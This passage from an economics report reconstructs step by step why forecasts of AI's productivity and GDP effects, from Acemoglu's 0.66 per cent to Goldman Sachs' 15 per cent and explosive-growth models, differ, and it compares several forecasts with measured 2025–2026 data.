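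Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks. In practice, a task that holds back the whole economy becomes very valuable to automate, so firms would direct their research at it. This makes long-lasting bottlenecks less likely when the obstacle is technical, though research does less to remove those caused by laws or by a preference for dealing with a person.

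### Evidence on AI in research

The feedback from ideas to more ideas could be strongest in AI research, because better AI can work on AI. Epoch AI uses an estimate, based on fields such as computer chess and computer vision, that 1 per cent more research effort makes software about 1.25 per cent more efficient in the long run. If AI did all the research, that software would supply 1.25 per cent more effort on the same chips, so each round of improvement would be larger than the last. The estimate is only slightly above 1, below which the gains would shrink from round to round, and the GATE paper describes the evidence on such numbers as very limited. Potlogea and Ho report that some AI researchers find GATE far too cautious because it does not let AI improve itself rapidly without more chips.

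In May 2026, AI Frontiers proposed testing whether research output across science as a whole starts to grow with spending on computing power instead of with the number of scientists. The signs were mixed then. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had cut months of work to hours, and drugs designed with AI were in clinical trials. But patents per researcher in the United States showed no clear upturn, and drug approvals took as long as before.

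These measures cannot settle the question because a patent or an approved drug comes years after the idea behind it, so figures from early 2026 mostly reflect research that people did with much weaker AI. Still, the contrast between protein shapes and drug approvals fits the weak-links account. AI can speed up one step enormously, but a new drug still has to go through laboratory tests and trials on patients. In the idea equation, Γ can be close to 1 for predicting a protein's shape and much lower for developing a medicine. Both models assume that machines eventually take over the slower steps too.

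### Stuart Russell's quadrillion-dollar valuation

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the largest number in this debate, valuing human-level AI at roughly $13,500 trillion, or $13.5 quadrillion. He assumed that it would give everyone on Earth the living standard of a rich country, which would raise world GDP about tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, an increase of $674 trillion.

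Russell turned this yearly income into a single sum by discounting, which means counting future money as worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, $105 next year is worth $100 now, and $100 in fifty years is worth about $9. An income of $1 a year that continues for ever is therefore worth only $20 today (1 / 0.05), so the calculation is:

$674 trillion / 0.05 = $13,480 trillion

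The result depends heavily on the discount rate and on when the extra income starts. The value is $22.5 quadrillion at a discount rate of 3 per cent and $6.7 quadrillion at 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, it falls to $5.1 quadrillion if the extra income starts in 20 years instead of immediately.

A valuation in the quadrillions is also less extraordinary than it sounds, because the $76 trillion economy that Russell started from was already worth $1.5 quadrillion when valued in the same way. He assumed that AI could raise output tenfold, and compared the result with an economy that never grows. At the usual 3 per cent a year, world output would grow tenfold in about 78 years without extra help from AI. At 30 per cent, it would take about nine. Russell therefore credits AI with the whole increase for ever, although AI would partly be bringing forward growth that might have happened anyway.

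## Where the gap comes from, assumption by assumption

Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent and Goldman Sachs' 15 per cent are both estimates of the gain in US productivity, and both start from ratings of which tasks AI could do, so the lower figure can be turned into the higher one by changing one assumption at a time. *AI Economics* (2026) writes Acemoglu's formula as four factors: the share of work AI can do, the part of that share where AI is cost-effective, labour's share of costs, and the gain per task. The steps in the table below are this report's rough reconstruction. Neither Acemoglu nor Goldman Sachs published them.

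### From 0.66 to 15 per cent

| Change | Calculation | Gain | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.53 × 0.27 | 0.66% | |
| Firms use AI for every exposed task | 0.20 × 0.53 × 0.27 | 2.9% | 4.3 |
| A quarter of work is exposed | 0.25 × 0.53 × 0.27 | 3.6% | 1.25 |
| AI saves 36% of labour, not 27% | 0.25 × 0.53 × 0.36 | 4.8% | 1.3 |
| Freed workers produce elsewhere, fully equipped | 1 / (1 − 0.25 × 0.36) − 1 | 9.9% | 2.1 |
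| AI creates new tasks and products | remainder | 15% | 1.5 |

The adoption assumption makes the most difference. Acemoglu assumes 23 per cent adoption within ten years, while Goldman Sachs assumes complete adoption. Replacing his figure with the bank's multiplies the gain by more than four, whereas using the bank's higher exposure figure increases the gain by only a quarter.

In Nathan and Grimberg's report, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs explains that he gets the saving of 36 per cent from the full set of studies that Acemoglu considered. That set includes the programming experiment that Acemoglu left out.

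Estimates that include what freed workers go on to produce measure labour productivity instead of TFP. Saving 36 per cent of the time on a quarter of all work frees 9 hours in every 100. If people spend those hours on other work, with as much equipment as everyone else has, 91 hours yield what 100 did before, and output per hour rises by 9.9 per cent. TFP rises by about half as much, because part of the extra output comes from the extra equipment.

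The formula does not explain the rise from 9.9 to 15 per cent, which comes mainly from Goldman Sachs's assumption that AI will create new tasks and products. A larger time saving on exposed tasks would produce nearly the same result without any new products. If AI halved the time these tasks take, which is the test that Eloundou and colleagues' raters applied, output per hour would rise by 14.3 per cent.

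### Goldman Sachs' reply to Acemoglu

Briggs made his own comparison in Nathan and Grimberg's June 2024 report. He began with Acemoglu's figure of 0.53 per cent, which includes the reduction for hard-to-learn tasks, and ended with a TFP gain of 9.2 per cent, which is the bank's 15 per cent multiplied by labour's 62 per cent share of income.

| Briggs's step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's TFP gain | 0.5% |
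| Exposure of 25% instead of 20% | +0.3 pp |
| All exposed tasks, not only those that are cost-effective today | +4.3 pp |
| Larger savings per task | +0.9 pp |
| More output from workers who keep their jobs | +0.8 pp |
| Workers moving to other jobs, and new tasks | +2.4 pp |
| **Goldman Sachs' TFP gain** | **9.2%** |
| More capital | +6 pp |
| **Goldman Sachs' GDP gain** | **15%** |

The two calculations agree well. With the larger savings per task included, Briggs's TFP gain is 6.0 per cent, equivalent to a 9.7 per cent gain in labour productivity (6.0 / 0.62). The reconstruction gives 9.9 per cent. The rest of Briggs's gain comes largely from new tasks and products.

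The close match is partly luck, because the number of points credited to each assumption depends on the order of the steps. Full adoption adds 2.2 points to a gain of 0.66 per cent, but would add far more if larger savings had already doubled that gain. Briggs dealt with this by averaging two orders. Comparing the assumptions as factors avoids the problem. Goldman Sachs assumes AI will automate 25 per cent of tasks and Acemoglu assumes 4.6 per cent, so this difference multiplies the gain by 5.4 in any order. The two TFP figures differ by a factor of about 17, so the remaining factor of 3.2 comes from differences in how much the economy gains from each automated task.

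Briggs's objection that Acemoglu ignores the gains from workers moving to other jobs is only partly right. Acemoglu's calculation, which uses Hulten's theorem, already counts freed labour at the value of what it used to produce. This assumes that the workers find other jobs, since GDP would not rise if they stayed idle. The calculation does leave out the additional gains from workers moving to more valuable work and from products that do not exist yet.

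For these, Briggs relies on history, citing research by the economist David Autor and colleagues which found that 60 per cent of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is good evidence that new kinds of work appear, but it does not measure how much they add to productivity, so it can't show whether 2.4 points is the right allowance.

### Acemoglu's answer

In an interview for the same report, Acemoglu told Nathan and Grimberg that the forecasts differ more over timing than over "the ultimate promise of the technology". He accepts that AI could transform scientific discovery and lead to new products, perhaps in 20 or 30 years, but expects few if any such changes within ten. He also doubts that more data and chips will improve AI as fast as the industry expects. Twice as much text from Reddit, for example, might help a model imitate casual conversation but not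 help it fix a customer's video service. On new tasks, he says the benefits of past technology are "not a law of nature" and depend on what people choose to build.

Timing explains part of the gap. Briggs puts AI's contribution to US GDP by 2034 at 6.1 per cent, and Acemoglu puts it at 0.9 per cent over the same ten years. Comparing the estimates over the same period cuts the ratio between them from about 17 to 7, and the remaining difference is a disagreement about what will happen by 2034.

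Both men defended their positions again two years later in *How will AI impact the labor market*, a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in June 2026. Briggs kept the 15 per cent and estimated that 9 per cent of American workers, or 15 million people, would have to change jobs over ten years. Employers already create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate 29 million, so he thinks a 5 per cent rise in job creation would absorb these workers. That rise would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over the ten years. Acemoglu, interviewed separately, said that no general law of economics makes job creation match job destruction. In his account, creation has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s, and men without a college degree have suffered most.

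They also disagree about the 23 per cent, though neither mentions the figure in the podcast. Acemoglu argues that most employers still lack reliable, ready-made applications, a "Microsoft Office version of AI", and that adoption will be slow if each company has to develop its own. Briggs argued in 2024 that deploying AI would cost very little once someone had built the application. Neil Thompson of MIT, whose research group produced the computer-vision study behind the 23 per cent, adds in the podcast that AI needs the right information. A system that gives medical advice needs access to private patient records, however good the model is.

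If suppliers sell such applications widely, the share of exposed work worth automating should rise well above 23 per cent, and Acemoglu's estimate would rise in proportion. He has hardly changed it, though. His latest figures, reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), are a TFP gain of about 0.55 per cent, with AI profitably automating about 5 per cent of tasks. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". Growth of 18 per cent a year would require that, but labour productivity would rise by nearly 10 per cent if firms only applied the savings measured in early experiments to a quarter of their work.

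### Products, business value and research

The Financial Times' *How to get big numbers when predicting AI’s effect on growth* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen thinks Acemoglu is wrong to leave new tasks and new products out of his formula. Acemoglu defends the omission by saying that the industry is concentrating on other things, such as digital advertising.

Counting better and more varied products raises PwC's 2017 estimate of the gain from AI from 5.8 to 13.8 per cent of world GDP, a factor of 2.4. But the evidence for this effect is much weaker than for savings at work, because PwC relied on one consumer survey and its own economists' judgement.

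Business value has no fixed conversion into GDP, but McKinsey's total clearly rises, by about sixfold, when it includes older kinds of AI and analytics along with small everyday uses of generative AI.

AI-driven research could matter more than either. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that using more computing power in research could double productivity growth, even without self-improving AI. US labour productivity had recently been growing by about 1.5 per cent a year when Hatzius and colleagues wrote their 2023 note. Doubling that rate would add another 1.5 percentage points a year, which is as much as their whole estimate for AI and about 20 times Acemoglu's.

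The extra 1 percentage point a year that Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expect from faster invention has less effect at first. It raises their gain from 18 per cent to about 30 per cent after ten years and 44 per cent after twenty.

Some of that help might only offset the growing difficulty of research. The Financial Times cites a 2020 study that found research productivity in the US economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, reviews several models in which the hardest steps of research hold back growth even when AI can generate ideas.

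### From 15 per cent to explosive growth

Even the most generous published inputs do not produce growth of 18 per cent a year. Suppose 60 per cent of work is exposed to AI, as Aghion and Bunel assume, and AI saves 80 per cent of the time on all of it, as Anthropic estimated from conversations. That would free 48 per cent of working time and raise output per hour by 92 per cent, or 6.8 per cent a year for ten years. No forecaster combines these inputs, and the result is still less than half the extra growth in Korinek and Suh's model.

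Larger gains require AI to do nearly all of the work. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If machines take over half of the work completely and people move to the rest, output per hour can at most double. At 90 per cent it can rise tenfold and at 99 per cent a hundredfold, so the step from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies output as much as the first 90 per cent did. The limit disappears only at 100 per cent, the level of automation behind the 18 and 30 per cent figures. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* attributes high estimates to AGI combined with AI that improves itself, but full automation and heavy investment are enough to produce these two figures.

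The fastest growth therefore depends on robots. On Goldman Sachs' podcast, Acemoglu estimates that physical tasks make up about half of the work in the US economy, and he calls the combination of AI and robotics the biggest unknown. If AI did all of the non-physical work and none of the physical work, output per hour could at most double, assuming people wanted both kinds of work in the same proportions as now. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 7 per cent a year, which is extraordinary by historical standards but far below 18 per cent.

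No existing data can show whether machines will reach the last few per cent of tasks. In Nathan and Grimberg's report, Briggs calls the larger forecasts possible but premature, because they assume AI far more capable than the models available at the time. AI has since become much better at desk work, which weakens his objection for that half of the economy more than for the physical half.

### The assumptions ranked

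The table ranks the assumptions by how much they change the result. "Quantity" means the estimates measure different things, "evidence" means their authors judge present-day evidence differently, and "capability" means their authors expect different things of future AI.

| Assumption | Lowest | Highest | Factor | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that machines eventually do | 25% (Goldman Sachs) | All of it (Korinek and Suh, Epoch AI) | 20 to 60 after ten years, over 100 after twenty | Capability |
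| Technology counted | Generative AI use cases (McKinsey) | All AI and analytics (McKinsey) | 6 | Quantity |
| Exposed work for which firms use AI | 23% (Acemoglu) | 100% (Anthropic) | 4.3 | Evidence |
| Exposed share of work | 20% (Acemoglu) | 60% (Aghion and Bunel) | 3 | Evidence |
| Labour saved per task | 25% (Arnon) | 80% (Anthropic) | 3 | Evidence |
| Overlap with earlier technology | Subtracted (Goldman Sachs, net) | Included (Nathan and Grimberg) | 3 | Quantity |
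| Date | 2034 (Nathan and Grimberg) | Full adoption (Nathan and Grimberg) | 2.5 | Quantity |
| Better products | None (Acemoglu) | 58% of the gain (PwC) | 2.4 | Evidence |
| Productivity measure | TFP (Acemoglu) | Labour productivity (Hatzius and colleagues) | 1.5 to 2 | Quantity |
| Costs that AI reduces | Labour only (Acemoglu) | All costs (Filippucci and colleagues) | 1.9 | Evidence |
| Faster research | None (Acemoglu) | 1 pp a year (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) | 1.7 after ten years | Capability |
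| Value counted | GDP (most estimates) | Business value (McKinsey) | not fixed | Quantity |

Several rows overlap, so multiplying all the factors would count some differences twice. The factor for research is an underestimate, because output in Korinek and Suh's extension eventually grows without limit.

Estimates can differ widely just because they measure different quantities. Two economists with identical views about AI could publish totals six times apart if only one of them included older technology.

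Most disagreements about evidence change the estimate by a factor of two to four each. Together they account for most of the 16-fold gap between Acemoglu's estimated TFP gain of 0.07 percentage points a year and Anthropic's 1.1. Better surveys and experiments could narrow this gap.

Of the assumptions, only the share of work that machines eventually do makes a hundredfold difference to the estimates. Goldman Sachs' estimated gain stops at 15 per cent once adoption is complete, while output in the fast-growth models keeps rising further above its baseline. Epoch AI's estimated gain is about 60 times Goldman's after ten years and more than 100 times after twelve.

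### Other explanations of the gap

AI Frontiers attributes the gap to three disagreements: which tasks AI can automate, whether institutions will slow it down, and whether it can automate innovation. This breakdown covers the biggest factor in the table but misplaces some of the others.

On tasks, it contrasts Acemoglu's belief that hard tasks will limit AI with Korinek's view that AI will gradually master them. This describes the gap between Acemoglu and the fast-growth models fairly well, but Acemoglu's estimate is small mainly because he expects firms to find AI unprofitable for most of the work it can already do. His explicit adjustment for hard tasks lowers the estimate only from 0.66 to 0.53 per cent.

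AI Frontiers illustrates the disagreement about institutions by comparing Goldman Sachs' estimate of 1.5 percentage points with the OECD's of about 0.5, but the first is for labour productivity and the second is for TFP. The OECD's range for labour productivity reaches 0.9 points, so part of the gap comes from the difference in measure. The bank also starts counting only when half of businesses have adopted AI, so its figure excludes most of the early delay, which the bank does not deny.

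People do disagree about innovation, but growth of 18 or 30 per cent does not depend on how that disagreement is resolved. The three disagreements also do not cover the saving per task, the value of better products or any difference in quantity.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reviews productivity estimates for use in a climate model and attributes their range to different methods and time horizons. This explanation is correct but incomplete. Putting Goldman Sachs' own figures on a common date removes only a factor of about 2.5 between them.

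In a 2026 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Verschuere and Cameron argue that forecasters focus too much on what AI can do now and too little on how fast it spreads and how much of each job it can eventually reach. They estimate the largest share of work AI could reach in each industry, from 12 per cent in construction to 75 per cent in customer service. They then model how quickly AI becomes able to do the work, firms provide the tools, workers reorganise their work around them, and employers cut jobs. They estimate that the United States would gain an extra $2 trillion a year in the long run, roughly 7 per cent of GDP.

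Separating access to AI from reorganising work around it is useful, because a firm can buy every employee a chatbot and gain very little. This distinction helps to explain the fourfold difference over adoption. But Verschuere and Cameron assume that the ceilings do not rise as AI improves, because better software can't do physical work, change regulations or replace personal relationships. They therefore assume an answer to the largest disagreement in the table. Under Amdahl's law, even their highest ceiling allows at most a fourfold rise in output per hour. The assumption may also be wrong, because better AI could make robots more capable and governments can change regulations.

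Much of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Goldman Sachs's comes from the data, despite the claim that data are rarely at fault when forecasts diverge this widely. The biggest factor is the 23 per cent figure, which Acemoglu took from a study of computer vision and applied to language models because nobody had measured the equivalent for them.

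## What has been measured so far

Some forecasts of AI's value were for 2025, so they can now be compared with what happened. The comparison is difficult because no statistical office publishes a figure for the output that AI causes, and most forecasters described a potential gain, which nobody can observe.

### Forecasts that have come due

In 2013 the McKinsey Global Institute examined more than 100 technologies and picked twelve as the most disruptive. *The disruptive dozen* (2013), an article on the findings, put their combined yearly impact at $14 trillion to $33 trillion by 2025. One of the twelve was the automation of knowledge work in fields such as law and medicine. In another article, the institute wrote that this alone "will generate" more than $5 trillion in 2025.

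The underlying report, *Disruptive technologies* by Manyika, Chui and colleagues, gave a more careful estimate of $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion, assuming that software could do the work of 110 million to 140 million full-time employees. It called this potential value and included benefits to consumers that GDP leaves out.

A shortfall can't disprove the figure as an estimate of potential, because firms might just have left the value unclaimed. Read as a forecast, which is how the articles worded it, the figure was almost certainly wrong. Software that could do much of this work reached the public only at the end of 2022. In March 2026, Lichtenberg cited US Census data showing that fewer than 20 per cent of business establishments used AI for anything. McKinsey's own 2026 estimate of what cost-effective AI could be worth worldwide, $2.52 trillion, is less than half of what the forecast implied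 for a year earlier, though the two cover different tasks.

In 2016 Facebook paid Analysis Group, an economic consultancy, to estimate AI's value over the following ten years. Chen, Christensen and colleagues estimated $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion in *Global Economic Impacts Associated with Artificial Intelligence*, assuming that AI would affect growth as earlier technologies had. The low estimate is based on broadband, to which one study attributed 0.25 percentage points of annual growth in rich countries. The high estimate is based on mobile phones, at about 0.31 points for the whole world.

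A comparison with industrial robots gave an estimate of $2.23 trillion, and one with investment in information technology gave $4.78 trillion, which the economists thought too optimistic. A separate calculation based on research spending and venture capital gave $0.36 trillion to $0.77 trillion, which they thought too low. They defended their final range partly by noting that it fell between the estimates they considered too optimistic and too low, so their prior sense of a reasonable answer influenced which evidence they used.

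The totals also leave out gains carried over from earlier years. Chen and colleagues multiplied each year's extra growth by that year's GDP and added the ten results. But an economy that grows by an extra 0.25 per cent one year is still 0.25 per cent larger the next, when it gains another 0.25 per cent. Including the carried-over gains raises the low estimate to about $8.5 trillion over the decade. The published $1.49 trillion is closer to the extra output rich countries would have in 2025 alone.

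Neither version can be checked against outcomes, because nobody can isolate an extra quarter of a percentage point a year in a decade that included a pandemic. For their higher broadband-based estimates, Chen and colleagues assumed that AI's "diffusion" would reach 19.65 per cent by 2025, matching the spread of broadband in OECD countries between 1997 and 2007. That assumption can't be checked either, because they defined diffusion as the share of a person's daily activities that AI produces or shapes in any way, which nobody measures. The $1.49 trillion figure doesn't depend on it.

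### McKinsey's review of its own forecast

McKinsey revisited one of its forecasts, for the "internet of things" (sensors and machines connected to computer networks). In 2015 it estimated that this technology could be worth $1.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion in 2020 and $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion in 2025. Chui, Collins and Patel (2021), in *The Internet of Things*, put the value achieved in 2020 at $1.6 trillion and cut the range for 2025 to between $2.8 trillion and $6.3 trillion.

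McKinsey describes $1.6 trillion as being in the lower end of the original range, but that figure is the top of its new range for 2020. The bottom is $0.74 trillion, a third below the lowest case from 2015. The new figures are also estimates, since McKinsey asked experts how far each application had spread and how much it had helped. McKinsey was reviewing its own forecast with its own method, which, if anything, makes the size of the cut more convincing.

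The reasons for the cut are directly relevant to AI. Slower adoption accounted for three-quarters of the reduction in the 2025 maximum, and smaller benefits per application accounted for the rest. Chui and colleagues concluded that the technology was good enough and that customers saw its value, but firms struggled with cost, security, installation and incompatible systems, and above all with reorganising their operations. About 70 per cent of manufacturers never got beyond trials. Homes were the exception. The use of devices such as robot vacuum cleaners, which require no such reorganisation, rose from 3 to 10 per cent in developed countries, faster than McKinsey had expected.

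McKinsey then moved the date to 2030, with a new estimate of up to $12.6 trillion, slightly more than its old maximum for 2025. The review covers only one technology, but it supports the view that AI forecasts are most likely to be wrong about the adoption share.

### PwC's path to 2030

PwC's $15.7 trillion estimate is for 2030, but its model also covers the years before then. PwC assumed that adoption would follow a curve halfway between a straight line and an S-shape, with an upturn around 2021 or 2022. On that curve, roughly two-thirds of the adoption expected by 2030 should have happened by 2026. The effect on GDP lags behind adoption because new firms need time to enter markets. If only half of the GDP effect expected by 2030 had arrived by now, world output would be about 7 per cent above the baseline.

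In 2025 the world economy was about 3 per cent smaller than PwC had assumed it would be without any new AI. PwC's baseline grows by about 3.0 per cent a year, while World Bank data show world growth of roughly 2.7 per cent a year between 2016 and 2025 at market exchange rates.

This shortfall doesn't refute the estimate, because the pandemic alone could explain it. PwC also warned that its results might not show up in growth figures because trade policy, financial crises and other shocks could cancel them out. The warning is fair, but it means that no GDP figure for 2030 could disprove the $15.7 trillion estimate. PwC's timing for the upturn in adoption looks good, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, although PwC couldn't have foreseen it.

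| Forecast | What it predicted | Can it be scored? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2013 | More than $5tn in 2025 from automating knowledge work | Only if read as a forecast | Almost certainly far too high |
| McKinsey, 2015 | $1.1tn to $3.6tn in 2020 from the internet of things | Yes, by McKinsey's own estimate | $0.74tn to $1.6tn |
| Chen and colleagues, 2016 | $1.49tn to $2.95tn by 2025 | No, the effect is too small to isolate | Unknown |
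| PwC, 2017 | World GDP up to 14% above baseline in 2030 | No, other shocks can excuse any result | About 3% below baseline in 2025 |

### Output per hour and GDP in 2026

Output per hour is the broadest measure of whether AI makes workers more productive. At US businesses outside farming, it rose by 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

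Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gave a much higher figure for the same quarter. Its 3.6 per cent is an annual rate, the growth that would result if the pace between the second and third quarters lasted a whole year. Output per hour rose by about 0.9 per cent in those three months. It must have risen by about 1.2 per cent in the previous nine months, an annual rate of 1.6 per cent. Swings of this size are normal, so growth over the full year is the better guide. In manufacturing, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 0.3 per cent in the third quarter.

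GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the same quarter, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is about twice the 2.1 per cent that Goldman Sachs considers sustainable. GDP can grow faster than output per hour when people work more hours, and it also includes farms and government. Part of the growth came from companies building data centres and filling them with chips.

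### How data centres enter GDP

Statisticians add up GDP from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre in Ohio, with $40 million going to American builders and equipment makers and $60 million to chip suppliers in Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. Subtracting imports removes the chips from the total because Americans bought them but did not make them, and it doesn't mean that the chips harm the economy.

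Subtracting imports greatly reduces AI investment's contribution to US growth. Lichtenberg reports that analysts expected the biggest cloud companies to invest $667 billion in 2026, 62 per cent more than in 2025. That implies an increase of about $255 billion, or roughly 0.8 per cent of US GDP. Goldman Sachs estimated in March that AI investment would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth after imports, and by September its estimate was at the bottom of that range. The companies also spend some of the money abroad, which further reduces the amount invested in the US.

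The part that remains in GDP is not evidence that AI is useful. Electricians' pay for wiring a data centre adds the same amount to GDP in the year of construction whether the centre later runs day and night or stands idle. GDP also does not deduct wear, so a company that replaces its chips every few years adds to investment each time, even if its computing capacity never grows.

When a person pays for a chatbot subscription, the payment counts as consumption in GDP. When a law firm pays $1 million for AI, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises and the law firm's falls by the same amount, because statisticians subtract what a business buys from what it sells. GDP grows only if the law firm then serves more clients, or frees people and money that produce something elsewhere. AI revenue can therefore grow quickly with very little extra output.

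### From faster tasks to more output

Experiments on single tasks, such as the ones Acemoglu used, end when the participant hands in the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also measured what happened after code was written. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

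Amdahl's law gives one explanation for the first loss. A rise of 180 per cent means that programmers do 2.8 times as much coding in the same time. If coding took 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and planning, reviewing and testing took as long as before, releases would rise by 30 per cent:

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) = 1.30

The result is what you would expect if AI sped up about a third of the job and left the rest unchanged, even if the extra code was useful. Newer agents that also test and review could reduce the loss, although some of the extra activity may well have been code that nobody needed.

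Better coding tools won't fix the second loss, because people have only so much time for apps, and a hundred new note-taking programs mostly compete for the same users. A firm's programmers can become far more productive, by any measure their manager would use, without the firm selling any more than before. Anthropic's 80 per cent figure is for time saved at the start of this chain, whereas GDP records what customers buy at the end.

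Ronnie Walker, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found a similar gap in what the managers of America's 500 largest listed companies told investors about the last quarter of 2025. According to Lichtenberg, 70 per cent of them discussed AI, 10 per cent quantified its effect for a specific use, and 1 per cent quantified its effect on profits. Among those who gave numbers for productivity, the median gain was about 30 per cent, mainly in customer support and software development. But Walker found no meaningful relationship between productivity and AI adoption across the economy.

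The 30 per cent figure is probably too high, because managers with disappointing results have little reason to announce them. But even if it is accurate, the two findings are consistent. Suppose customer support and software development make up 4 per cent of the economy and a fifth of that work gets the 30 per cent gain. Total output then rises by about 0.24 per cent (0.04 × 0.20 × 0.30), which is too small to detect in data that move by more than that in an ordinary quarter. If every firm in both fields got the gain, the total would be 1.2 per cent. Walker's result rules out a large effect by early 2026, but not a small one.

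He did find early signs in hiring. Companies that mentioned AI when discussing their workforce cut job openings by 12 per cent over a year, compared with 8 per cent at all companies. Those companies may have been expecting productivity gains they did not yet have. For the whole labour market, the link with AI adoption was small and not statistically significant.

### What GDP leaves out

Consumer surplus will never show up in these figures. The same change can even raise consumer surplus and lower GDP, as when someone uses a free chatbot for a tax return instead of paying an accountant $200.

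Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated how much users value generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They offered American adults a choice between keeping generative AI for the next month and giving it up for a sum of money. The sum varied from person to person, so the share who accepted each amount shows how much users value access. The average was about $98 a month, or roughly $97 billion for 2024 across 82 million users. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a newer figure of $172 billion a year by early 2026, a little over half a per cent of US GDP.

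If the two figures are comparable, the consumer surplus grew by $75 billion, or about 0.25 per cent of GDP, in just over a year. By Acemoglu's formula, AI adds only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent to GDP in a typical year, so the consumer surplus, which GDP doesn't count, may so far be growing faster than the GDP gains he expects.

Survey values of this kind are rough. Many people use a chatbot both at home and at work, so part of the value they report comes from help with their job, which GDP already counts if it raises output. Adding the whole surplus to a GDP gain would count that part twice. A few enthusiasts who demand large sums can also raise the average well above what a typical user would ask for. People may also value AI partly because everyone else has it, as Acemoglu argues about social media. A student who would hate to be the only one in class without a chatbot might not mind if nobody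 had one.

Even so, the consumer surplus doesn't support the largest forecasts, because PwC, Goldman Sachs and Epoch AI all predicted gains in GDP, which excludes it. It is more relevant to McKinsey's older estimates, which included benefits to consumers, but $172 billion in the United States is still far less than $5 trillion worldwide.

### Which estimates fit the data

Most of the estimates imply something about output per hour today. The table adds each one to 1.2 per cent, the pre-pandemic average that Goldman Sachs uses as its starting point. Cunningham notes that Aghion and Bunel expected the effects in their historical comparisons to start in 2024. In 2024, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) assumed that its boost would apply over the next decade.

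| Estimate | Extra growth in US output per hour by 2026 | Total with a 1.2% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Arnon | close to zero | about 1.2% |
| Acemoglu | 0.1 pp | 1.3% |
| Aghion and Bunel, if AI resembles computers | 0.8 pp | 2.0% |
| Aghion and Bunel, if AI resembles electricity | 1.3 pp | 2.5% |
| BIS | at least 1.5 pp | at least 2.7% |
| **Measured, year to third quarter of 2026** | | **2.1%** |

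The measured figure is closest to the total from the comparison with computers, but this is weak evidence for that comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2.1 per cent is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Productivity was therefore growing at least as fast when fewer firms used AI and the models were much worse, so something else must explain a good part of the growth. With the 1.5 per cent baseline that Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek used, every total in the table rises by 0.3 points, and the total from the comparison with computers slightly exceeds the measured figure.

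The data count against a boost to productivity growth of 1.5 percentage points or more starting in 2024. They also count against Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points if it is read as describing what is already happening, because underlying productivity growth would then be only 0.3 per cent. The default run of Epoch AI's model fits the data worst, because world growth is nowhere near the 23 per cent it gives for 2027. Epoch AI's modellers considered that result extremely unlikely.

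The data so far don't rule out Acemoglu's estimate, but no national figure could confirm it, because an extra 0.1 points a year is far smaller than the revisions statisticians routinely make to productivity growth. The data don't rule out Arnon's estimate either, because he expected almost no effect this early. Goldman Sachs' gross estimate of 1.5 points can't be tested yet, because its ten-year period begins when adoption reaches the halfway mark, and adoption in early 2026 was still far below that.

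### Why a slow start does not rule out acceleration

Forecasters who expect large gains later have good reasons to expect small ones first. Factories had electric motors for decades before they rearranged their floors around them. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe a further effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). If five of a firm's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI, the firm sells about 5 per cent less than it could have. The new way of working is a valuable asset, but the statistics don't count much of it as investment. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, then rises by more than the true gain once the firm starts using what it built.

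Amdahl's law also implies a slow start. Automating the first 10 per cent of work raises output by only 11 per cent, while going from 80 to 90 per cent doubles output. Even if automation advanced at a steady pace, most of the gain would come near the end, so someone who expects explosive growth in the 2040s should also expect the modest growth seen in 2026.

If slow growth fits a forecast of later acceleration as well as a forecast of none, it supports neither. The case for very fast growth has to rest on how quickly AI takes over more kinds of work, including research, which national accounts record late and imprecisely. Adoption surveys and studies that follow a product from first draft to sale should show a change sooner.

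Goldman Sachs' gross figure would be the easiest to check of the large estimates whose forecast dates have not yet arrived. If it is right, output per hour should be about 6 per cent above its old trend four years after AI reaches half of American businesses, a gap too large to attribute to a few good quarters.

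## How the figures change as they are repeated

Most people read these estimates in news stories or other organisations' reports, whose writers often change the original wording. Writers turn upper limits into forecasts and yearly sums into ten-year totals. These changes account for some of the difference between the headline figures.

### PwC's $15.7 trillion since 2017

PwC wrote in *Sizing the prize* that AI could contribute "up to" $15.7 trillion in 2030, in 2016 prices and compared with a baseline of steady growth. In a box headed "Net effect of AI, not growth prediction", it asked readers to treat the result as the potential size of a prize, not an estimate of future growth.

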